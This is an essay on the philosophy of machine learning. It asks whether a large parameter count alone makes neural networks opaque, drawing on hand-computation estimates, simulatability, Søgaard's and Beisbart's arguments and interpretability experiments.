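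Willison (2024) notes in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review* that Meta trained its Llama 3 models, including the small version with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Training the small version therefore took about 3 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²³ steps. One person would need about 114 quadrillion years to do this by hand, roughly 8 million times the age of the universe. If all 8 billion people on Earth shared the work and never rested, they would need about 14 million years. Training GPT-2 small would take one person 3.3 trillion years, based on the estimate in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 28 billion tokens.

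Making a network smaller does not help much with training it by hand if the amount of data stays large. The smallest model that Kaplan and colleagues trained had 768 parameters, not counting its embeddings. Their standard training run had 250,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 131 billion tokens in all. Training 768 parameters on that much data by hand would take one person about 96 million years, although a forward pass would take about two hours.

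Training even microgpt by hand would take one person too long. Its standard training run uses 1,000 names, one at a time. If these average six letters, the forward and backward passes take 76 million steps, or about 106 years at ten seconds a step and 2,000 hours a year. The person would also have to update all 4,192 parameters after every name.

People have trained simpler systems by hand, though. In the early 1960s Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, built a noughts-and-crosses player out of 304 matchboxes, one for each position the opening player could face. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square on the board. To choose a move, Michie found the box for the current position and drew a bead at random. After a loss he removed the beads drawn during the game. After a draw he returned each bead with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more,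 so good moves became more likely. The bead counts were parameters set by training, and each update took moments because a game involved only a few boxes. The matchboxes improved over a couple of hundred games.

### Four grades of feasibility

When people say that someone could compute a network's output by hand, they may mean that it is possible in one sitting, in one working life, for a team, or only in principle. At ten seconds per step, these claims differ enormously:

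| Grade | Limit | Calculations within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| In one sitting | about 4,000 steps in 11 hours | exclusive-or, one letter from microgpt |
| By one person in a working life | about 29 million steps in 40 years of 2,000 hours | a name from microgpt, one image with the digit network |
| By a team | about 58 million steps a year for 80 people, 46 billion for 64,000 | one token with GPT-2 small, and perhaps one with 49 billion active parameters |
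| In principle | any finite number of steps | training Llama 3 |

GPT-2 small doesn't belong in the second row, even though 39 years is less than a lifetime, because that figure assumes the person never sleeps. At 2,000 hours of work a year, one token would take more than four careers.

In principle, a person needs very little to compute a network's output. Aaronson, in *Force multiplier*, reports that the computer scientist Andrew Drucker, who had no special training in mental arithmetic, multiplied two ten-digit numbers in his head in seven hours, using remembered pictures in place of notes. Aaronson points out that the same method could carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. It could therefore run a neural network, but that doesn't establish whether anyone could finish the calculation within a lifetime.

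The grades also depend on the tools. A trajectory that took 12 hours with a desk calculator took 30 seconds on ENIAC, which was 1,440 times faster, and a modern laptop can compute a token with GPT-2 small in a fraction of a second. Anyone who claims that a calculation is too long for humans has to specify what equipment those humans have.

### Does one more parameter ever make the difference?

The limits in the table are not sharp. If a person can do 3,536 steps in one sitting, they can surely do 3,537, since one more step takes only ten seconds. It seems that adding one step never makes a feasible calculation infeasible. But if we apply this principle enough times, starting from the exclusive-or network, we reach the false conclusion that a person could compute one of GPT-2 small's tokens in one sitting.

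This is a version of the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. In the 1970s the philosopher Michael Dummett discussed a version about numbers, which he called Wang's paradox: 0 is small, and if any number is small, so is the next one, so all numbers are small.

The paradox suggests a bad argument that size cannot make a network opaque, because no single parameter ever turns a transparent network into an opaque one. The same reasoning would prove that nobody ever becomes old, since no single second makes a young person old.

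One response is to choose a cut-off. If a working life allows exactly 28.8 million steps, then a person could finish a calculation of that length but not one that is a single step longer, so one step does make a difference. A regulator might need a rule of this kind, but the exact number would be arbitrary. Assuming nine seconds per step instead of ten would raise the cut-off to 32 million.

It is more natural to treat feasibility as a matter of degree. For example, we can measure it by a person's chance of finishing a calculation without a mistake. Suppose that they get each step wrong with a probability of one in a million, which is generous. Their chance of completing n steps correctly is then 0.999999ⁿ:

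- one letter from microgpt (3,536 steps): 99.6%
- one image with the digit network (79,400 steps): 92%
- one token with GPT-2 small (123.5 million steps): about 2 in 10⁵⁴

Each step lowers the chance by at most a millionth, so one more step makes almost no difference. But over millions of steps, the chance falls from near certainty to practically zero without any sudden drop. The lack of a sharp boundary is therefore no reason to deny that size makes a calculation infeasible.

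Treating feasibility as a matter of degree leaves open how feasible the calculation must be for a network to be transparent. Whether a network is opaque in Beisbart and Räz's sense depends on what counts as a "reasonable time" for following its calculations. The digit network is opaque if that means one sitting, but not if it means a working life. GPT-2 small is opaque on both readings. Even a person who finishes the digit network's calculations after 28 days may not know why the score for 7 is the highest of the ten.

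## Does working through a calculation amount to understanding it?

Suppose a clerk works out by hand, over decades and without a mistake, which token GPT-2 small predicts after "The capital of France is". "Paris" gets the highest of the 50,257 scores. If we ask the clerk why, they can show us every multiplication and addition on their worksheets, but they may have no other explanation.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a similar position. The man knows no Chinese, but he sits in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones that come in. His replies look like a Chinese speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word. Searle was arguing about whether computers can understand language, which is a separate issue, but his example shows that a person can carry out a program correctly without knowing what makes its output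 right. Unlike Searle's man, the clerk understands the input and the output, because they can read English and know that Paris is the capital of France. They still can't say why these weights turn one into the other.

### Following the rules without knowing why

A person can also carry out a four-line calculation without understanding why it works. To multiply 13 by 24, they write the two numbers side by side. They repeatedly halve the left number, ignoring remainders, until it reaches 1, and double the right number each time. They then cross out every row with an even number on the left and add up the remaining numbers on the right.

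| Left | Right | |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24 | keep |
| 6 | 48 | cross out |
| 3 | 96 | keep |
| 1 | 192 | keep |

The total is 24 + 96 + 192 = 312, which is correct. A child could learn this method in a few minutes and never get a wrong answer, without knowing why it works. It works because 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, and the odd numbers on the left mark exactly these powers of two, so the rows we keep are 1 × 24, 4 × 24 and 8 × 24.

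Someone who knows why the method works can do things that the child can't. For example, if we forget to cross anything out, the child has to do the sum again to find the result. Someone who knows why it works can see at once that the four rows add up to 15 × 24, and that the same mistake would turn any left-hand number from 8 to 15 into 15.

Beisbart makes this point about computer simulations by imagining a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked the result of every step in a simulation. Susan may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and rose above 1 at the next, without realising that the first fact partly explains the second. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Beisbart draws here on the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that understanding why something happened includes the ability to draw conclusions about similar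 cases that didn't happen.

A clerk who worked through a few hundred tokens, which would take a few thousand years, might notice that a certain hidden unit has a high value whenever the text is about cities. But they would learn this by comparing worksheets and looking for patterns, which the rules of the calculation don't require.

### Understanding a calculation that nobody could finish

Nobody could sort a billion records by hand, but we understand very well how computers do it. One method, merge sort, relies on the fact that two sorted piles are easy to combine. The earliest remaining record is always on top of one of the piles, so we can keep comparing the two top records and taking the earlier one. We start with a billion piles of one record each and repeatedly merge the piles in pairs, which leaves a single sorted pile after 30 rounds. This takes up to 29 billion comparisons, which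 would take a person about 9,200 years at ten seconds each.

The explanation is the same for eight records as for a billion, and it also covers individual results. A record ends up in place 700,000,000 because exactly 699,999,999 others come before it. We also know, without comparing any records, that adding one that comes before all the others would move every other record down one place.

Merge sort is a short program with a huge input, whereas a large network is itself huge, but we can also build a huge network that sorts. For two positive numbers a and b, let h = ReLU(b − a). Then a + h is the larger of the two and b − h is the smaller. With 3 and 5, h is 2, which gives 5 and 3. In 1968 the computer scientist Ken Batcher published a scheme for wiring such comparisons together to sort any list. Sorting 2³⁰ numbers (about a billion) this way takes about 235 billion comparisons, more than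 merge sort needs, because the wiring can't depend on the results of earlier comparisons. A neural network built this way would have more than a trillion nonzero weights, and Batcher's scheme would explain all of its outputs.

Being able to compute an output by hand is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for knowing why it follows. But these examples don't show that anyone can understand a large language model. Batcher knew why his scheme worked before anyone built it, whereas nobody knows in advance why the weights set by gradient descent will work, and there may be no short explanation to find.

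Climate simulations are an intermediate case. Beisbart discusses a run of the British Met Office's climate model HadCM3 that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. No human could check the arithmetic, but he thinks scientists can still know why the result arose, because they know the starting conditions and the model's equations and have tested whether the program solves those equations accurately enough. Understanding why is much harder, since they would have to be able to infer how the 0.44 metres would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently.

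The number of steps matters here because nobody can trace a change in the cloud equations through all of them. But Beisbart adds that if someone could reliably infer the effects of such a change by thinking about the model's oceans and atmosphere, the simulation would no longer be opaque to them, however many steps it contained. On this view, a large number of steps causes opacity only when people can't infer the results without following those steps.

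### Simulatability

Some accounts do define transparency by whether a person can work through a model's calculations. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton gives the best-known one in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He divides transparency into three levels: the entire model (simulatability), its individual components such as parameters (decomposability), and the training algorithm (algorithmic transparency). A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton takes this to mean that, in a reasonable time, the person can start with the input and the parameters and work through every calculation needed to produce the prediction.

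Linear models, rule lists and decision trees have a reputation for transparency, but Lipton warns that very large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. At ten seconds a step, a linear credit score with 10,000 weights takes about 28 hours to compute by hand, while the exclusive-or network takes a minute. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that a very large number of simple rules would stop a person from working out the decision in their head. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares supposedly interpretable methods, limits the depth of its decision trees so that they remain simulatable.

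Trees also show that a person can step through a model's calculation without being able to contemplate the whole model, as Lipton himself points out. A person can follow any one prediction of the tree with 20 levels in a few minutes, but can't take in its million tests at once.

Later authors have often kept only the part that is easy to measure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that researchers assess simulatability by whether a person can reproduce the model's output in a reasonable time and within a reasonable margin of error, and that there is no standard procedure for this. By this measure, the clerk falls short only by being too slow. Some questions in the paper's survey asked for the output of a mathematical formula, and others asked how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. The second kind comes closer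 to what Beisbart and Hills mean by understanding, because it is about cases the person has not calculated.

Meeting even the full definition of simulatability doesn't guarantee understanding. Someone can hold the whole halving-and-doubling method in mind, carry it out in seconds, and not know why it gives the product. Simulatability works better as a test for small linear models and trees, because their steps already mean something to the person doing them. If a tree asks whether an applicant's income is above £20,000, anyone who follows the path can see the reasons for the decision. The steps in a neural network rarely have a meaning this clear to the person doing them.

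Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, summarises the philosopher John Zerilli's distinction between tractable, intelligible and fathomable models. A model is tractable if a computer can run it. It is intelligible to the extent that people can work out what the relationships between its parts mean, and fathomable to the extent that a person can see immediately how it gets from features to outputs. The credit score with 10,000 weights would be intelligible, since each weight belongs to a known fact about the applicant, but hardly anyone would call it fathomable.

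### How much can a person hold in mind?

Contemplating a model "at once" depends on working memory, which holds the few things a person is currently thinking about. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that it is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. If each parameter counted as one item, even the nine-parameter network would be too large to contemplate at once.

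But the limit applies to chunks, and a chunk can contain a great deal. Someone who knows of the FBI and NASA can remember the letters F-B-I-N-A-S-A as two items rather than seven. In the 1970s William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players chess positions for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct the boards. Masters placed far more pieces correctly than beginners when the positions came from real games, but lost nearly all their advantage when the pieces were arranged at random.

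The exclusive-or network is easy to hold in mind for the same reason, since we remember what its two hidden units do instead of nine separate numbers. Writing down every intermediate result lets the clerk carry out a calculation too long to remember, but it doesn't show the clerk how to group the parameters into chunks. How much of a network a person can contemplate therefore depends on both the number of parameters and whether the person knows a good way to group them.

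### What happens when people try

A few experiments have tested how size affects people's ability to work with a model. Each varied a different measure of size.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied the number of features in a linear model, and with it the parameter count. They asked 1,250 people to predict apartment prices, 252 of them without a model. The rest were split into four groups of about 250. Two groups used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two used a model with all eight. For each model, one group could see the coefficients and the other saw a black box. Participants with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own.

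People who could see the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow the model's advice more closely than others, and people who could see the coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors suspect that information overload was the cause. This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain models by displaying their arithmetic, since the display helped people reproduce the output but made it harder to judge whether it was sensible.

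Slack and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, studied operation count. They recruited 1,000 people and had them work out the outputs of small decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks. (A logistic regression is a weighted sum that a final function turns into a probability.) In a second task, people had to say what the output would be if the input changed. The results cover 930 attempts at each task for each kind of model:

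| Model | Correct output | Correct output after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. The trees' lead is much too large to be chance, but the difference between logistic regression and neural networks on the first task could be. The effect of operation count is also hard to separate from the effect of model type, because trees need operations that are both fewer and easier, since comparing two numbers takes less effort than multiplying them. The second task resembles the what-if questions that Beisbart uses to define understanding, but participants who understood nothing could get full marks by redoing the arithmetic with the new input.

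Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They varied the length of the explanation, which is closest to description length, by changing the number of rules and the length of the clauses. They also varied the number of new concepts by either spelling out a recurring combination of conditions each time or giving it a name and using that throughout. They expected naming to save time.

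An earlier paper from the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found the opposite. People answered about 15 seconds faster in one setting and 12 seconds faster in the other when the recurring combination was left unnamed. Each additional unit of length added three or four seconds to their response time, and people were less satisfied with longer explanations. Accuracy fell much less, so people mostly coped with the length by taking more time. In the 2019 experiments, new concepts again affected performance more than repeated variables did.

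Chunks that people already know differ from ones they have just been given, so the result about names does not necessarily contradict what psychologists know about chunks. A chess master has had years to learn the patterns, while participants in these experiments had a few seconds and had to look up each new name before they could use it. An expert who studied one network for months might benefit from concepts that would slow down a newcomer.

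All of these models are very small. The eight-feature model of apartment prices has nine parameters including the intercept, as many as the exclusive-or network, and GPT-2 small has about 14 million times more. A participant who worked for an hour at ten seconds a step would complete 360 steps, while one token with GPT-2 small takes 123.5 million. The decision sets had to be short enough for people to read on a screen. These experiments give good evidence that people make more mistakes or take longer as a model grows from very small to slightly larger. We can't infer from them how well experts with time and software would understand a model with billions of parameters. The experiments also mostly measured whether people could work out the output, which the clerk can do too.

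### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument in the 1970s. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. Appel and Haken listed more than 1,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then verified that each arrangement is "reducible", which means that any map that contains it and needs five colours could be turned into a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

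Nobody could have done the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem by hand in a reasonable time. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof is not surveyable, meaning that mathematicians cannot definitively check it by hand. He thought that accepting the theorem anyway changes what we mean by a proof, because our confidence now rests partly on the reliability of a machine.

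Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the arrangements, with the help of a computer. He thought that we need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, and that a new way of surveying doesn't change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected the same year that the reliance on experience wasn't new, since mathematicians had always trusted long calculations without repeating them.

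The replies have held up well on whether the four colour theorem is true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in which a computer checks every logical step, and few people now doubt the result. But the proof still disappoints some mathematicians. William Thurston wrote in the 1990s that the controversy reflected a wish for a proof that people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Gonthier's work made the proof more certain but didn't help anyone understand why four colours suffice.

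The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extend surveyability from proofs to simulations, and call a simulation opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart accepts that this is an obstacle but thinks it captures only part of what people mean by opacity. Scientists have long known how to check a program they can't follow, by running it on problems with known solutions. He also mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Its rules are easy to learn and anyone can check a single step, but it is very hard to see how a complicated pattern came about.

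Surveyability seems even less important for neural networks, because hardly anyone worries that the computer has multiplied the weights wrongly. If two machines both give "Paris" the highest score, the arithmetic is settled, but we still want to know why "Paris" scored highest.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, rejects using Teller's argument to say that people understand a network with the network's help. On that view, a scientist who wants to know what would happen with a different input can run the network. Beisbart gives two reasons for rejecting it. The understanding would belong to the scientist and computer together, whereas the question was about the scientist. The network's calculation also may not contain any explanation for the pair to use. The second reason is stronger. We let people use calculators and notebooks without denying that the understanding is theirs,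 but another output from the network is only another fact to explain unless the scientist can find a pattern in the outputs.

### Are networks black boxes at all?

Some researchers deny that there is anything left to understand. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call the claim that nobody knows how neural networks work "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that we know the mechanism of these systems because people designed and built them, and that we also know what they are for and which mapping from inputs to outputs their makers wanted them to approximate. They suspect that talk of mystery helps companies sell AI. They add that every computational system, from a pendulum to a database, does things we can't predict, yet experts still understand such systems. They also ask why understanding one unit of a network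 should not carry over to thousands of units that each do the same simple thing.

They are right that we can understand a system without being able to predict its output. We can't say where a double pendulum will be in a minute, or what a billion records will look like once sorted, though we understand both pendulums and sorting. They are also right that no part of the mechanism is hidden. Søgaard makes the same point by comparing networks with doctors. A doctor whose sleep apnoea patients all happened to have bushy eyebrows might start diagnosing people by their eyebrows without knowing it, and we would need to read the doctor's mind to find out. In a network, every step of a forward pass is explicit, and we could print it out.

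Printing GPT-2 small's calculation for one token, at 50 steps to a page, would take about 2.5 million pages, or a stack some 120 metres high if printed on both sides. Søgaard thinks complexity is the only reason we can't interpret such a process directly. But length can't be the whole problem, since the printout of merge sort would be more than 200 times as long and we can explain its result without reading it. We can do this because we have a summary of what merge sort does, and we have no comparable summary of GPT-2 small.

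Knowing the mechanism in Guest's sense isn't enough to understand a calculation. If the last weight in the exclusive-or network changes from −2 to −1, so that y = h1 − h2, the outputs become 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is the "or" function. The layout, the ReLU units and the training method are the same, so someone who knew only these would not know which function the network computes. Knowing the intended function isn't enough either, because h2 can do opposite jobs in two networks that both compute exclusive-or. A network also may not do what its developers intended, as with the cancer detector that relies on the make of the scanner.

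The argument from single units has the same difficulty. If we understand one unit, we know what it does to its inputs. But in a deep network those inputs come from other units, and what they stand for depends on all the weights before them. The comparison with databases also fails in an important respect, because an engineer can trace a database's surprising answer to particular records, while a surprising token cannot usually be traced to a single entry.

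Part of the disagreement is about words, as Guest and colleagues suggest when they complain that "understanding" is not a technical term here. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* defines a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny, and every network with published weights meets this definition. Duede likewise calls networks fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but says that their logic is "largely semantically unintelligible", because in general we can't interpret the mathematics in terms of the things the network is about. These claims are compatible, and a network that is transparent only in this mathematical sense is still inference-opaque in Søgaard's sense.

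According to Beisbart, understanding a network also requires a higher-level description of what it does with its information. He compares weather forecasts from conventional simulations with those from networks. Programmers build the laws of fluid motion into a simulation, so they know that its calculations rest on an explanation of the weather. People can train a forecasting network with almost no knowledge of meteorology, and its predictions can be nearly as good, but its developers don't know whether it has picked up a physical law or only a set of useful correlations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of networks, try to find out which it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand.

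This worked in at least one case. Beisbart describes a network that Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained on the orbits of the planets. They searched for a formula that matched the values inside the network and found Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out" because they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network from the start.

Beisbart doubts that such an explanation would always help. He expects that what networks contain will usually be too complicated for a person to reason with, because they have so many parameters. But one line of algebra was enough to summarise the forces that the planetary network had learned, regardless of how many weights it had. Gravity follows an unusually simple law, though, and nobody knows whether there is a similarly short explanation of why a language model gives one word a higher probability than another.

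## Is a large parameter count enough to make a model inference-opaque?

Most deep networks have several properties that might make them hard to explain, and they usually have them all at once. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, considers five that other writers have blamed:

- Size: the network has an overwhelming number of parameters.
- Continuity: it calculates with numbers that can vary by any amount, not with a fixed set of symbols.
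- Nonlinearity: its output is more than a weighted sum of its inputs.
- Instrumentality: its hidden units and weights have no defined meaning.
- Incrementality: it learns from small batches of data that arrive in a particular order.

He concludes that size is the only one of the five that is sufficient for inference-opacity. He thinks incrementality explains training-opacity instead.

### Adding one property at a time

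Søgaard takes a model that people already consider transparent, such as a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier, adds one property in the most natural way, and considers whether the result is opaque. If it is, he calls the property a sufficient source of opacity. He adds properties rather than removing them because, he points out, removing one from an opaque network would make it transparent only if that property were the sole source of opacity. A book, for example, can be hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, and shortening the sentences won't make it easy.

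One of his transparent models is a decision tree that returns 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is the exclusive-or function again, with colours and shapes instead of zeros and ones, and anybody can see why the tree gives each answer.

A reviewer told Søgaard that his test applies the method of difference, described by the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. If two cases are alike in all but one respect, and an effect occurs in only one of them, then the difference is the cause of the effect or part of the cause. A lit match is only part of the cause when a room full of gas explodes, because a match alone isn't sufficient for an explosion. Similarly, if a tree becomes opaque when it grows, size can make the difference for trees, but it takes a further argument to show that size would do the same to any other model. The test is more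 reliable when the model stays transparent, because one such case shows that a property is not sufficient for opacity, though the property could still contribute to it together with others.

### Trees and classifiers with a million parameters

Søgaard doesn't number his premises, but his argument about size needs these five:

1. Small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers are inference-transparent.
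2. Giving them millions or billions of parameters changes only their size.
3. Nobody can get to know that many parameters or hold them in short-term memory.
4. Often no small subset of the parameters settles the output, so nobody can get by with fewer.
5. People who can't hold in mind the factors that decide a model's outputs can't say why, in general, it gives them.

It follows that a large enough tree or Naive Bayes classifier is inference-opaque, and that size alone made it so.

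Søgaard expects many machine-learning researchers to reject this for Naive Bayes. The classifier treats its features as independent, so it seems we could go through the parameters one by one and pick out those that matter. He replies that this works only if the problem has a sparse solution, meaning that a few features are enough. Suppose that 100 features each cast one vote for or against an output, and 60 vote for it. It takes 51 of those 60 to guarantee the result regardless of how the others vote. With a million features of equal weight, the shortest list that guarantees the result has 500,001 entries.

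His own example is a classifier that separates positive from negative film reviews. A 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a 100-word review eight and four. We can crudely explain the verdict on the longer review by saying that these eight words outweigh those four. At the same rate, a 1,000-word review would have 80 positive words and 40 negative ones, which is more than anyone can hold in mind. For decision trees, he asks us to imagine thousands or millions of nested if-else statements, which "would be lost on most of us".

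The film example varies the length of the review, though, not the parameter count. The same difficulty arises with a vocabulary of only 2,000 words if the review is 1,000 words long, and it doesn't arise with a vocabulary of a million words if the review is six words long.

A summary can also replace a list that is too long to remember. No small group of voters settles a national election, but we can explain why a candidate won by saying that more people voted for her. At a shareholders' meeting, where votes have unequal weights, we can say that the holders of most of the shares were in favour. Søgaard could fairly reply that this explains every election equally well. "The positive words outweighed the negative ones" is true of every Naive Bayes classifier that calls a review positive, even one trained with the labels swapped. To explain a particular classifier, we also have to say which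 words it counts as positive. That may take a million facts, or just one phrase if nearly all the words with high weights are words of praise.

### Continuity, nonlinearity and instrumentality

Søgaard argues that continuous values don't make a model opaque. Naive Bayes multiplies probabilities, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and small Naive Bayes classifiers are transparent. To the objection that they may be easy to understand only because probabilities are familiar, he replies that a perceptron, an early kind of network with a single layer, is a similar model without probabilities, and that one extra function turns it into a logistic regression, whose output we can interpret as a probability. A small decision tree that tests a person's height and age, which are also continuous, is easy to follow too. If he is right, restricting a network's values to two options won't make it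 transparent.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call a function linear if it meets two conditions. Its value for a sum of inputs must equal the sum of its values for those inputs, and multiplying its input by a constant must multiply its output by the same constant. ReLU is nonlinear because it fails the first condition. For example, ReLU(3 + (−3)) is 0, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) is 3.

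Søgaard thinks functions that apply a different rule above a threshold are easy to grasp, since simple tax systems do the same. Small decision trees are nonlinear but transparent, so nonlinearity isn't enough to make a model inference-opaque. He also adds nonlinearity to Naive Bayes. A classifier that estimates the probability that a product review is positive can also find opinionated reviews, if we pick those with a very high or very low probability. This extra rule is nonlinear but easy to understand.

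Someone might understand one ReLU and still be lost in a sequence of them. Søgaard answers with a sequence of two steps:

- f = 3x + 4 if x is greater than 30, otherwise f = x
- g = 4f + 3 if f is greater than 15, otherwise g = x

| x | f | g | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 15 | x | x | 10 gives 10 |
| above 15, up to 30 | x | 4x + 3 | 20 gives 83 |
| above 30 | 3x + 4 | 12x + 19 | 40 gives 499 |

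These steps are not strictly ReLUs, because f jumps from 30 to more than 94 as x passes 30, and a ReLU is continuous. The example still supports his point that a person can sort a short sequence of thresholds into a few cases. He grants that a long enough sequence would be opaque, but he counts its length as size. He says the same about functions with many inputs.

Instrumentality is the complaint that hidden units don't stand for anything. *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (Boge, 2022) attributes what-opacity to deep networks alone, and Søgaard suspects that the same complaint underlies this view. He compares hidden units to compound quantities in physics, such as mass, which is volume times density. A small decision tree that tests mass would not be opaque, even though "mass" is shorthand for a combination of two other variables.

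But mass has a familiar meaning, so a tree that tests it isn't instrumental in the sense that worries people. Søgaard's clustering example is better. A clustering method sorts data into groups that need not match any category people already use. Yet if it divides customers by age and spending, we can still explain that it put someone in group A because she is closer to that group's average. Søgaard concedes that a variable becomes hard to understand when it combines a great many inputs in a complex way, but he again attributes this to size.

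He treats the properties unevenly. He tests nonlinearity by adding one or two thresholds, but size by adding a million parameters. Adding one parameter to a small tree wouldn't make it opaque either. When someone proposes adding a comparable amount of nonlinearity or instrumentality, he counts that amount as size, so no amount of either property could pass his test.

A model with few parameters can carry out a long sequence of calculations by reusing them, so parameter count is not the only relevant measure of size. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes measuring opaque serial depth, which is roughly the length of the longest chain of calculation that a model can carry out without producing anything people can read on the way. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies this measure to DiffusionGemma, a language model that revises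 a block of text over as many as 48 steps. If people can't interpret what the model passes from one step to the next, the upper limit on its depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the limit of 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. The difference is due to the number of steps.

Søgaard accepts in a footnote that parameters are not all alike. He says some functions of N inputs need 2^(N−1) + 1 parameters in a network with one hidden layer, but only a number proportional to N in a network with 2 log₂ N layers. For 16 inputs, the shallow network needs 32,769 parameters, while the deep one has eight layers and needs far fewer parameters. He adds that depth makes a network more complex by adding interactions, but maintains that opacity results from size in both kinds of network. If interactions cause the opacity, though, parameter count is only a rough indication of how opaque a network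 is.

### Twenty tests out of a million

Large trees and large Naive Bayes classifiers use very few of their parameters to compute any one output, whereas a dense network uses all its weights. The tree with 20 levels, for example, has 2²⁰ leaves but applies only 20 tests to each input.

| Model | Parameters | Used for one output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with 2²⁰ leaves | 2.1 million | 21 | 0.001% |
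| Naive Bayes with a million word weights, 100-word review | 1 million | about 100 | 0.01% |
| Digit network with 100 hidden units | 79,510 | 79,510 | 100% |

Some versions of Naive Bayes also treat the absence of a word as evidence. This makes little difference, because the software can add up in advance the evidence for a review with no words, then correct that total for the 100 words that occur.

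If the large tree refused somebody a loan, a bank employee could read out the 20 tests in a few minutes, and those tests would be the complete reason for the refusal. No such list exists for the digit network, although it has less than a tenth as many parameters as either of the other models. Ranking the three models by parameter count therefore gives the wrong order for how hard their individual outputs are to explain.

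Søgaard can reply that his definition concerns why a model gives its outputs *in general*. The 20 tests explain one refusal, and the tree has another 1,048,575 paths. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* between local interpretation, which concerns the parts of a single data point that affect a prediction, and global interpretation, which concerns the features that matter in general.

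This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that short paths alone make a tree transparent, but only if "in general" in the definition requires an overall explanation, one that covers the outputs together. If experts need only be able to explain any output we choose, the large tree easily meets the standard, since every path has 20 tests. But even reading the whole tree might not give someone an overall explanation. At ten seconds for each test and each answer, the reading would take just under three years of 2,000 working hours each. By then the reader would have forgotten most of the tree, and they still might not be able to say what kinds of applicant it refuses.

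The reply is less convincing for Naive Bayes, because one short explanation covers all of its outputs. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, and the list of weights gives the amounts. The list is long, but a reader can see what "wonderful" does without studying the other words. In a tree, by contrast, the effect of a test depends on the tests before it. A high income might lead to approval on one path and make no difference on another.

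Even if we require an overall explanation, trees and networks still differ in a way that size can't account for. Experts can explain any single output of the large tree, but not its outputs as a whole. They have trouble doing either for the digit network, even though it has fewer parameters.

### Can we understand a large linear model piece by piece?

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, allows that a model can be large but easy to inspect. He calls a model fathomable if it is simulatable in Lipton's sense, and intelligible if people can inspect it without having to take it in all at once. Simple linear regression is both. Long rule lists, boosted decision trees and random forests are intelligible but not fathomable. He classes convolutional networks and human beings as neither.

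He allows that a linear model stops being fathomable when it has too many dimensions, but he says it remains intelligible because the only obstacle is the limited working memory and attention of the people studying it. He contrasts this with the "in-principle opacity" of neural networks. The phrase is too strong, since his reason is that it is "practically impossible" to disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs, but there is a real difference. In the spam filter, removing the word "prize" from an email divides the odds of spam by six, regardless of the other words. This would still be true if the filter had a million words in its vocabulary. In the digit network, the effect of darkening one pixel depends on the rest of the image.

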